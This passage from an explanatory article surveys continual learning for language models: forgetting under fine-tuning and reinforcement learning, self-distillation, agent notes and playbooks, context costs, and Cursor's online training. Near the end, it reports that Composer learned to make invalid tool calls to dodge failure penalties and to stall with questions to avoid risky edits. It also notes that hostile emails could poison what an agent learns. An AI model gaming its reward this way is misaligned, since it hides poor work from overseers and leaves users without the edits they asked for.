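The first factor is slot $i$'s share of all lookups in the current training batch. $B$ is a set of 1,000 background batches of general text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use slot $i$. A slot with 10% of the lookups scores $0.1 \times \log 1 = 0$ if all 1,000 background batches also use it. A slot with 4% of the lookups scores about 0.18 if 9 background batches use it. Training updates only the slots with the highest scores.

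Lin and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.3 billion weights. They turned 1,000 trivia questions into statements and taught them to the model one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single statement. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which taught the model at least as many of the new facts. In a second test, on 1,824 Wikipedia passages learned one after another, the sparse method again matched the others on the new material, with much less forgetting.

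The comparison used a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) for the sparse method than for the others. When all the methods used the same optimiser, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin. A greater practical obstacle was that the memory layer had to be present during pre-training, which rules out most existing models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add memory layers to already trained models, and also reports minimal forgetting. In both sets of tests, the models learned facts, and it is less clear that a skill such as negotiating with suppliers would fit into a few hundred slots that the rest of the model rarely uses.

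### Different speeds and fresh units

In 2025, Google researchers proposed Nested Learning, which treats a network as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own update speed. Their test model, Hope, has a series of blocks, some of which update after a short stretch of text and others only after a long one. This resembles the division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex in McClelland and colleagues' theory. A slow block adds up its corrections over the whole stretch before it updates. The update therefore takes account of both A and B if both occur in that stretch, as in replay, but does nothing to protect A if A last occurred before the stretch began. Hope predicted text better than standard models of similar size, but all the models tested were far smaller than commercial ones.

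Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, is more confident about a different method, continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. Sutton and his former student Javed founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that they hope to run such an agent on 20 watts.

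The best-known experiments with continual backpropagation test plasticity, not this claim, and Amii, the Canadian research institute where Sutton is a fellow, presented them that way. Dohare and colleagues designed their experiment with 100 kinds of image to exclude forgetting as an explanation. Resetting could even cause forgetting. At (0,2), the two-weight model depends on $w_2$ for task A, but B's second input is 0, so $w_2$ looks useless during a long stretch of B, and resetting it to 0 would make the model forget A.

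One argument supports Sutton's side. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta describe resetting as a search for useful units, and note that search methods such as simulated evolution avoid catastrophic forgetting, though they require a lot of computation. The training software could also use an estimate of which units are useful to choose which ones to leave unchanged. But this would protect task A only if the estimate still reflected that a unit was useful long ago, and someone would have to show that it does so in a large network.

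### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Much of the recent progress on forgetting in language models came from comparing two standard training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on a model's own current outputs is called on-policy, and training on outputs from elsewhere is called off-policy.

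Suppose a model answers a question with a, b or c, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both b and c are correct. If we sample answers from the model and train it only on the correct ones, it moves towards giving b with probability 0.75 and c with probability 0.25, because it already gives b three times as often as c. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model towards the answers in a given dataset. If that dataset contains only c, the model moves towards always giving c. Both methods lead to a model that always answers correctly, but in this case fine-tuning moves it much further from its original probabilities.

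The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far. For a new distribution $q$ and an old one $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Moving to probabilities of 0.75 for b and 0.25 for c gives a KL divergence from the original distribution of $\ln 2.5$, or 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for any distribution over b and c. Moving to c alone gives $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning favours the solution closest to the original model and therefore forgets less. They prove that it favours the closest solution in a simplified case, with right-or-wrong rewards and a mathematically convenient set of possible models that real networks don't match.

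KL isn't symmetric, and the paper's proof and experiments use opposite directions. The proof minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})$, the version in the example. In the experiments, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$, averaged over questions from the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. In the example, this second version is infinite for both solutions, because the new models give no probability to an answer the base model often gave. Real models give every answer some probability. If each abandoned answer keeps 1%, the divergence is about 2.1 nats for the mixture of b and c and 3.2 for c alone, so the mixture is still closer to the base model.

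Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with each method, varying the settings, and compared the best combinations of new and old abilities from each. As the new skill improved, scores on six benchmarks of older abilities hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new skill was mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

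To look for the cause of forgetting, the researchers trained a simple network on handwritten digits, accepting any even digit as the label for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. They then measured how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The distance the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, even when they weighted it by Fisher information, much as elastic weight consolidation does. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

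The same experiment shows that on-policy training isn't the only way to reduce forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's own outputs and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than the one they trained with reinforcement learning. So the answers a model is trained towards matter more than the training method. But these labels can be calculated only in a toy problem. The researchers also concede that nobody knows why a large shift on the new task harms performance on old ones.

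### How large the difference is

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Each model learned to follow precise instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or combine given numbers into a target number. They then tested it on the tasks it hadn't trained on, which included mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The answers for supervised fine-tuning came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. The results for the larger models, in percentage points, were:

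| Model and new task | Supervised: improvement | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: improvement | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
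| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. Supervised fine-tuning taught models to follow instructions better but caused larger losses. In the other four comparisons, which covered knowledge and arithmetic, it was ahead only once, by one point.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the reinforcement method one at a time. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and removing it left the results mostly the same. Models trained with a simpler algorithm from 1992, which doesn't compare answers, learned less but also forgot little. The most likely remaining explanation for the reduced forgetting was that the model trains on its own answers.

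Those answers have to be fairly recent. A model still forgot heavily when it trained on correct answers it had written before training began. When it wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned about as much as it did from the 70-billion-weight model's answers. This helps vendors, because producing answers in large batches is cheaper than producing them at every step.

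This result fits poorly with the KL explanation, since training on answers that a model wrote itself at the start should keep it close to where it began. Chen and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across their smaller models. A small Qwen model that learned general knowledge from its own initial answers moved 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it was trained on the larger model's answers instead, it moved further, by 9.2 nats, but lost less, 11.9 points.

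Another proposed explanation comes from a simulation that represents a model as a curve with two humps. One hump represents what the model already knows, and the other lies near the new task but not on it. Supervised training uses examples only from the new task, and it can fit them quickly by taking probability away from the old hump. The on-policy method trains on examples drawn from the model itself, and it mostly moves the second hump onto the new task. In the simulation, overlap with the old knowledge, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.12 under supervised training and by almost nothing under the on-policy method. With a single hump, the on-policy method did slightly worse than supervised training, and with two humps it also began to forget when the new task lay far away. If real models behave like this, on-policy training should protect least against forgetting when the new task is unlike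 anything the model has done before.

### Learning from an example without copying it

Reinforcement learning needs something to score the answers. A program can check arithmetic, but nobody grades each letter that an office manager writes. The office does have examples, though, such as the letters a predecessor left behind.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from examples on-policy. It uses one model in two roles. The student receives only the task $x$, while the teacher also receives an expert's example $d$ and an instruction to answer in its own way. The student writes an answer, and at each token the method compares the student's probabilities with those of the teacher. Training then moves the student towards the teacher:

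$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,d)\big)$$

In the earlier small case, the expert's example might be answer c, and supervised fine-tuning would push the model towards c alone. A teacher with c in its context may infer why c is correct and also raise the probability of b, which is closer to what the model would have produced without training. The method thus turns the teacher's in-context learning into a lasting change in the model's weights.

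The method depends on a teacher that is both right and close to the student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to choose the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the problems without examples and all of them when it acted as the teacher, with one example in its context. The teacher was 0.68 nats away from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same examples.

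They then trained one model on tool use, chemistry and medical questions in sequence. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next one began. Another test used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were newer than the model's training data. After self-distillation, the model got 89% of the answers completely right, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. The original model, without this extra training, scored 91% and 100% when given the right article with each question, so self-distillation came close to the results of perfect retrieval.

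Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a capable model. On chemistry, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but was four points ahead at 7 billion and seven points ahead at 14 billion. Students sometimes copied phrases like "Based on the text..." from the teacher, although they had been given no text. The method struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, the kind of distant target for which the two-hump simulation predicts trouble. Models also still lost some old abilities. The follow-up paper *iSDFT* (2026) calls the original method a "maximum-plasticity choice" because it treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution at every token, when a trainer could also aim for a point between the student and the teacher.

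Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replaced the expert's example with feedback on the model's own attempt. They call this self-distillation policy optimisation. In one of their illustrations, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and then receives the comment that $n$ shouldn't be included. The teacher is the same model with that comment in its context. It rereads the attempt and assigns new probabilities to each token. The learning signal for a token $y_t$ is

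$$A_t = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. If the student gave the faulty "+ 1" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is about −2.1, and training makes that token less likely. Tokens on which the two agree get a signal near zero. GRPO would only have recorded that the whole answer failed, and if every attempt at the question had failed, it would have learned nothing.

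Hübotter and colleagues' method averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. On programming problems with error messages as feedback, it scored 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. These results measure learning but not forgetting. However, this type of feedback is closer to what a model would get in an office than a numerical reward is, because a colleague is more likely to write "don't copy in the client" than to score an email.

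### Is it the data or the learning rate?

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in where the training answers come from, what they optimise, how much feedback each answer gets, and how strongly each step changes the weights. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the effects of some of these differences by having small models learn from large ones.

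They trained Llama models with 8 billion weights as teachers for medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. A student with 1 billion weights then learned to match its teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. They compared the two on text generated by either the student or the teacher, keeping everything else the same. They also independently varied the direction of KL in the training objective and the learning rate, which was either 0.00001 or 0.00005.

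The source of the text made little difference. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. With either text, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. In a finer series of arithmetic tests, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less at nearly every learning rate. With one direction of KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$, the lower rate almost eliminated forgetting without hurting performance on the new skill. Training on the student's own (on-policy) text did help with harder versions of the arithmetic task, but this advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

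This is good evidence against the idea that on-policy data protects old abilities by itself. It is weaker evidence against the earlier comparisons, because Piskorz and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning against ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had also tried supervised fine-tuning with a low learning rate. Their models forgot less but didn't learn the new task as well, even with more training. The student models in Piskorz and colleagues' work may have avoided this problem because they saw the teacher's full probabilities at each token, whereas supervised fine-tuning shows a model only the one token in the training text. If so, the richness of the feedback is important, and self-distillation also provides rich feedback.

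A high learning rate can't easily explain all the losses in the table above either. Chen and colleagues trained those models at 0.000005, half the lower of the two rates Piskorz and colleagues used, and the Llama model still lost up to 38.5 points. Larger models need lower rates, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable. But Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tried many settings for both methods and still found a gap between them.

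The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A higher learning rate can move a model further from its starting point, so it could cause forgetting through the same shift that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal measured. They had already shown, with a network trained on specially chosen labels, that off-policy data can be safe. Most likely, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning as developers usually practise it, and training on a model's own answers is one of several ways to keep the changes small. Vendors therefore have reason to try a low learning rate with detailed feedback before paying for on-policy training, as long as someone tests the model's old abilities afterwards.

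*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why self-distillation can forget less than supervised fine-tuning. It describes reasoning as a walk through a network of possible steps, some trivial and some difficult. An example for supervised fine-tuning specifies every step, so training changes the model's choices all along the path, including at trivial steps that other tasks share. A hint for self-distillation names only the difficult steps, so training changes only those. The paper proves that self-distillation can keep old tasks while supervised fine-tuning can lose them. The proof relies on two strong assumptions, that tasks never conflict over the difficult steps and that the model already handles the trivial ones. The first may well fail in an office, where two partners can want opposite things at the same difficult step.

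### What the experiments leave out

The training sequences are short and the models are small. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught three skills in a row, and Chen and colleagues taught one at a time. Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 facts, but all of one kind and to a model with 1.3 billion weights. The largest model trained in these studies had 14 billion weights, and Transformer describes continual-learning research models as nowhere near the scale of a commercial release. A test with three skills can't distinguish updates that each lose 0.1% of an old ability from updates that each lose 1%, but the difference matters in a long sequence. If a model were updated nightly and the losses compounded, 78% of the ability would remain after 250 working days at the lower rate, and only 8% at the higher rate.

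Marek and colleagues found that, among small models, the larger ones forgot less, and this may hold for bigger models too. Self-distillation also worked better in larger models. Both trends support the optimists, but neither has been tested on a frontier model learning hundreds of different lessons over months.

Learning from a single event is a separate difficulty. The office manager finds out only once that the owner of the printing firm resents written reminders. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, five per question in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, but the manager can't send the owner five versions of a reminder to see which one offends him. Lin and colleagues come closest, because they start with a single statement of each fact. They still had to paraphrase it to fill a training batch, and the statement already contained the lesson, which an irritated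 reply from the owner doesn't. Someone first has to work out that the reminder caused the irritation, and whether the problem was its wording, its timing or that it was in writing.

None of these methods determines what is worth learning. In every experiment, researchers chose the material and knew that it was correct. Sparse memory finetuning selects where to store a fact but not whether to store it, and self-distillation trains the model on whatever example or feedback it receives, without checking that it is right. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave faulty examples and ordinary user conversations to future work, but both are common in an office. The printer may have been curt with everyone that day because he had the flu, a partner may ask for an exception that she never wants repeated, and an email with new bank details for a supplier may come from a fraudster. A model that trained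 on all three every night could get worse at its job even if it remembered them perfectly.

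## Can stored notes and long contexts replace changes to the model itself?

An agent that keeps its lessons as text has some protection against bad ones, because people can find and delete them. If it has saved a fraudster's bank details as a supplier's, someone at the firm can remove the note. The agent also avoids catastrophic forgetting, since its weights don't change. But it depends on how well the harness stores its experience and selects from it.

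### What agents store and what they lose

Most agents combine several of these methods:

| Method | What the harness stores | What the model reads later | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message, document and tool result | All of it | Nothing until the context is full, though the model may overlook details |
| Summary (compaction) | A short account that replaces the original in the context | The summary | Details and reasons that seemed unimportant at the time |
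| Notes | Facts and lessons the agent chose to record | All the notes, or an index of them | Whatever it didn't think to record |
| Retrieval | Documents or past events in a searchable store | The few passages that best match the task | Relevant passages the search misses, and often the order of events |
| Skill files | Instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with code | The file, when such a task comes up | The cases behind the instructions |
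| Evolving playbook | Short entries that the agent adds and corrects | The whole playbook or the most relevant entries | Lessons it never drew from its experience |

Compaction often loses the reason for a decision. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, complained in 2025 that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a code comment, so that it is in the context whenever the agent considers changing that code, but he wasn't sure that this worked yet.

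Repeated rewriting can do more damage than a single summary. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that did everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as email, while a language model rewrote all of its lessons at each step. At step 60, the lessons filled 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next rewrite, the model cut the lessons to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no lessons.

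Retrieval leaves the original documents intact, but standard systems return a flat set of passages without showing which event came first. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, store events in a network instead and link them by time. The strength of a link between events at times $t_i$ and $t_j$ is

$$w = e^{-\lambda|t_i-t_j|}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01 per day, events one day apart have a link strength of 0.99, and events 90 days apart have a link strength of 0.41. A search starts from the events that best match the question and follows links from them at random. In a small study with a frozen 8-billion-weight Llama model, this method ordered events about 5% more accurately than standard retrieval. To keep the network small, DYNA also deletes events that are old or have few links. That rule would work badly in an office, where the printer may have taken offence only once, in a quiet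 week five months ago, and his reaction would be among the first events deleted.

### Playbooks that grow entry by entry

Zhang and colleagues designed Agentic Context Engineering to avoid the collapse they had observed. It divides the work into three roles. A generator attempts the task, a reflector draws lessons from the record of the attempt, and a curator turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the playbook, so no language model rewrites the whole text. Each entry has counters for how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. The software also removes entries that are nearly identical in meaning to others. An office manager's playbook might contain the entry "Phone the printer about late orders", marked helpful four times and harmful never.

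DeepSeek-V3.1 played all three roles, so the lessons didn't come from a stronger model. On the app tasks, the playbook raised the average score from 42.4% to 56.1% when the agent learned only during the test. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with concise rules, because the models can pick out what is relevant. They accept some exceptions, such as the number puzzle Game of 24, for which one reusable rule may be enough.

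A playbook needs reliable feedback. In the app tasks, the agent could see whether its code ran. When it labeled terms in financial documents without being told the correct answers, the playbook lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. On financial calculations, the playbook raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the answers. Much of an office manager's work gives less feedback than running a program does, so some of the playbook's entries would be guesses about why something went wrong.

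In this design, people decide in advance how the agent keeps its playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that revises both the context and the procedure for building it. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. Revising the procedure gives the agent some control over the update procedure $U$. In Zhao and colleagues' ranking, a learner needs such control to be placed above the bottom tier.

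### Could six months of work fit into the context?

Patel sets out both sides of the argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026. Optimists accept that models need far more training examples than people do, about a million times as many by his estimate, but point out that developers train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions. On this view, users need the model to learn quickly within a session, and models have become faster at this as developers have done more reinforcement learning. People often say that a new employee needs six months to become productive. If six months of work fitted into the context, the optimists argue, a model could learn the job there without any change to its weights.

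Mowshowitz had defended a similar view against Patel's earlier essay, which compared an AI's notes to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone: each student makes one attempt, and the next has to play after reading notes on what went wrong. Mowshowitz replied that a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, write its own tools, and retry from exactly the same mental state. He thought that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. This argument is good for tasks that someone can turn into a procedure, but weaker for judging the mood of a printer, which is hard to program.

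Patel raises several separate doubts in a 2026 essay. One is that learning within a session may not extend from hours to months. Reinforcement learning works best when a developer can run a thousand copies of the same task in parallel, as with a programming problem, but nobody can replay the founding of a business a thousand times to see which decision mattered. Developers are therefore betting that training on short, repeatable tasks will produce a model that learns well over long, unrepeatable ones. Whether it will is still an open empirical question, as Patel says.

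He also argues that compressing experience helps people to generalise. A person who has handled a thousand invoices remembers few of them but knows what a suspicious one looks like. A model with a thousand invoices in its context has all the details but must work out the pattern again in every session, unless it has saved a note describing the pattern. The evidence is mixed on whether training the weights works better than putting the material in context. In the self-distillation experiments on recent disasters, the model answered slightly better with the right article in its context than after training on the articles, but those questions tested facts rather than skills.

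Patel's complaint about waste matters more to developers than to any single employer. By his figures, running models for users takes 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power, and this work currently does little to improve the models. An AI office manager that keeps everything it learns in one firm's files could still be excellent for that firm, but other firms would gain nothing from what it learned.

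### What a six-month context would cost

A growing context also needs more and more memory. For each token in the context, every attention layer stores a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which carries its content. Together they form the KV cache. It saves the model from recomputing them for each new token, and its size per token is

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times b$$

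where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) in each layer, $d$ the length of each key or value, and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 is there because each head stores a key and a value. As an illustration, a large model might have 80 layers with 8 heads, 128 numbers per key or value, and 2 bytes per number. It needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 kB.

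If the office manager reads and writes a million tokens a day for 120 working days, the cache for all 120 million tokens would take up about 39 TB. That would fill about 490 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip with 80 GB of memory. The actual figure could be higher, because *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports 84 GB for a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 128,000 tokens, which is twice what the formula gives. The text itself takes up only about 480 MB at four bytes per token, so the firm can store all of it, but the model can't hold it all in context at once.

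Long contexts also slow the model down, because it has to read the whole cache for every token it writes. When Eyuboglu and colleagues increased the context from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens, the peak output of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 fell by a factor of 77.

Some newer architectures shrink the cache by keeping the full history in only one layer out of six and limiting the others to recent text. In the example, that would cut 39 TB to about 6.6 TB. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) tested how this design affects recall by hiding a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text and prompting models with 3 billion weights to find it. The model with full attention in every layer found it 99% of the time, compared with 21% for the one-in-six design. Larger models may do better, but memory would remain a problem for a full six-month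 history, because even a cache 100 times smaller would take about 390 GB for each firm.

A playbook is much cheaper. Its text stays mostly the same from one task to the next, so a provider can reuse the cache. When Zhang and colleagues ran theirs through OpenAI's service, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which lowered the bill for input by 82.6%. This makes it affordable to give an agent tens of thousands of tokens of selected lessons, although someone or something still has to choose them.

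### Between the context and the weights

Several methods compress a context through training instead of selecting passages from it. A Cartridge, for example, is a small KV cache trained to replace a large one. The model first generates both sides of question-and-answer conversations about a set of documents. Training then adjusts the keys and values in the small cache until the model's predictions match those it would make with the documents in its context. The method resembles self-distillation, except that the model's weights stay frozen and the result is a separate file.

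On average, Cartridges matched the quality of the full context with 38.6 times less memory. When Eyuboglu and colleagues skipped the quizzing and trained the cache only to predict the documents word for word, it memorised them perfectly but answered other kinds of question badly. The same memory saving would shrink the office manager's 39 TB to about 1 TB, although the tests covered texts of only 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. Cartridges suit documents that many people consult and that rarely change. An office adds new material every day, so it would have to retrain its Cartridge often or keep adding new ones, which a model can load together.

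Test-time training goes further and changes the weights while the model reads. In Tandon and colleagues' version, the model sees only the last 8,000 tokens directly. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on that block:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the average error in predicting the next token in block $i$. An ordinary model gains little from such steps, because its training didn't prepare it for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights $W_0$ so that the model would predict well after its updates. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a frozen layer next to it that protects what the model learned before.

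At 128,000 tokens, this model ran 2.7 times faster than one with full attention and predicted text slightly better. It also predicted better in a test where the comparison model could see the entire text, so the updates added something that reading alone did not. But it found the hidden pass-key only 6% of the time. Compression had removed a detail that looked irrelevant, and it could remove an invoice number for the same reason, so an office manager with this kind of memory would still need files for exact information. Tandon and colleagues tested only single texts, starting from $W_0$ each time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over months of updates.

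*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write its own training material. The model reads a passage, lists some implications, and trains on them. It then answers questions without the passage, and reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that led to better answers. Accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% for training on the passages themselves. The model's material also worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. However, the reward depends on having questions with known answers, and no one writes such questions about everyday office work. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle rewrite any part of its own learning procedure. In practice, these systems choose only the training data and settings, and the update method stays fixed.

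### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, already updates model weights from everyday use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

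$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor says it turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result, and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison run on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

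This partly answers Patel's complaint that developers waste what models could learn in deployment. But Cursor trains one model for everybody, so Composer learns what programmers in general want. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches of data. A firm of forty people produces far less data, and may produce only one useful reaction about its printer in six months. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, and the startup Engram has a similar aim. On the podcast episode *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's co-founder Jessy Lin said that models now lack an understanding of new and changing contexts more than they lack raw intelligence, and that Engram wants to build such contexts into the weights. Lin was describing an aim, and the evidence from Cursor doesn't show that it would work for a single office.

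### Deletion, bad feedback and re-testing

Information is easier to delete from stored text than from a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can read a playbook and remove an entry, for example to comply with European or Californian privacy law. Training on a client's letter makes small changes to many weights that also serve other purposes, and no simple operation reverses them. A vendor could give each firm a separate adapter or Cartridge and delete all of it, but removing one letter would probably require training a new one without that letter. If the vendor trains a shared model on every firm's correspondence, it must also keep the model from reproducing one firm's letters for another.

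Bad feedback can come from the model's own behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

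Deliberate manipulation is a greater danger for a model that learns from one small firm than for one trained on billions of tokens from many users, because a single supplier's emails could be a large share of what it learns from. Notes are vulnerable too, since an agent can save a false claim as easily as train on it. Zhang and colleagues found that their playbook still helped when some of its lessons were harmful, and that the agent fell below its original performance only when every update was hostile. In an office, though, one wrong bank account number could cause a serious loss.

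Every weight update also requires new tests. Cursor can run its tests several times a day because it has one new version to check at a time. A vendor that updated separate models for 1,000 firms every night would have 1,000 versions to check, each of which might have lost different abilities. An agent with frozen weights still needs testing, because new notes also change its behaviour, but its mistakes are easier to trace. The vendor can remove a note, rerun the task and see whether the mistake disappears.

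## Do current AI agents get better with experience?

We can measure how much an agent has learned from experience by comparing its score with that of an identical system that starts fresh. A high score after six months isn't enough, because the agent might have scored as well at the start. In 2026, researchers made this comparison with frontier models and found that most agents benefited from experience, but only modestly. The agents were better at reusing facts they had recorded than at working out a strategy or a method.

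### Gain and normalised gain

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six sequences of 12 to 120 tasks. The tasks in a sequence share something the agent can discover, such as the layout of a database, the structure of a program or the habits of a poker opponent. Each agent attempted every task both with and without experience from earlier tasks in the sequence, so a hard task lowered both scores.

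The six sequences use different scales, from forecasting accuracy to poker winnings. To combine them, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement that the fresh system left:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{kept}} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here $\bar r^{\text{kept}}$ and $\bar r^{\text{fresh}}$ are the system's average scores on a sequence with and without its experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. On the database sequence, for example, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model scored 22.1 of 40 points with its experience and 8.2 without it. This is a gain of 13.9 points and a normalised gain of 13.9 / (40 − 8.2), or 44%. No system could reach 100%, because full marks require answering every question correctly, including the first, without ever looking at the database.

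The agent with the highest score may not be the one that improves most with experience. On a sequence of software bugs, an agent that used Agentic Context Engineering, the playbook method from the previous section, scored highest, with 11.6 of 19 points. It would have scored 10.0 without any experience. An agent with the memory system Mem0 scored 11.1, but its gain from experience was nearly twice as large.

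A system can also gain a lot from experience and still perform badly. In a sequence of medical studies, agents had to estimate how long different groups of patients would survive. The system with the largest gain had the lowest score, worse than if it had predicted the average survival rate for every group. Its gain was so large only because its estimates were even further off without experience.

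### A database that changes halfway

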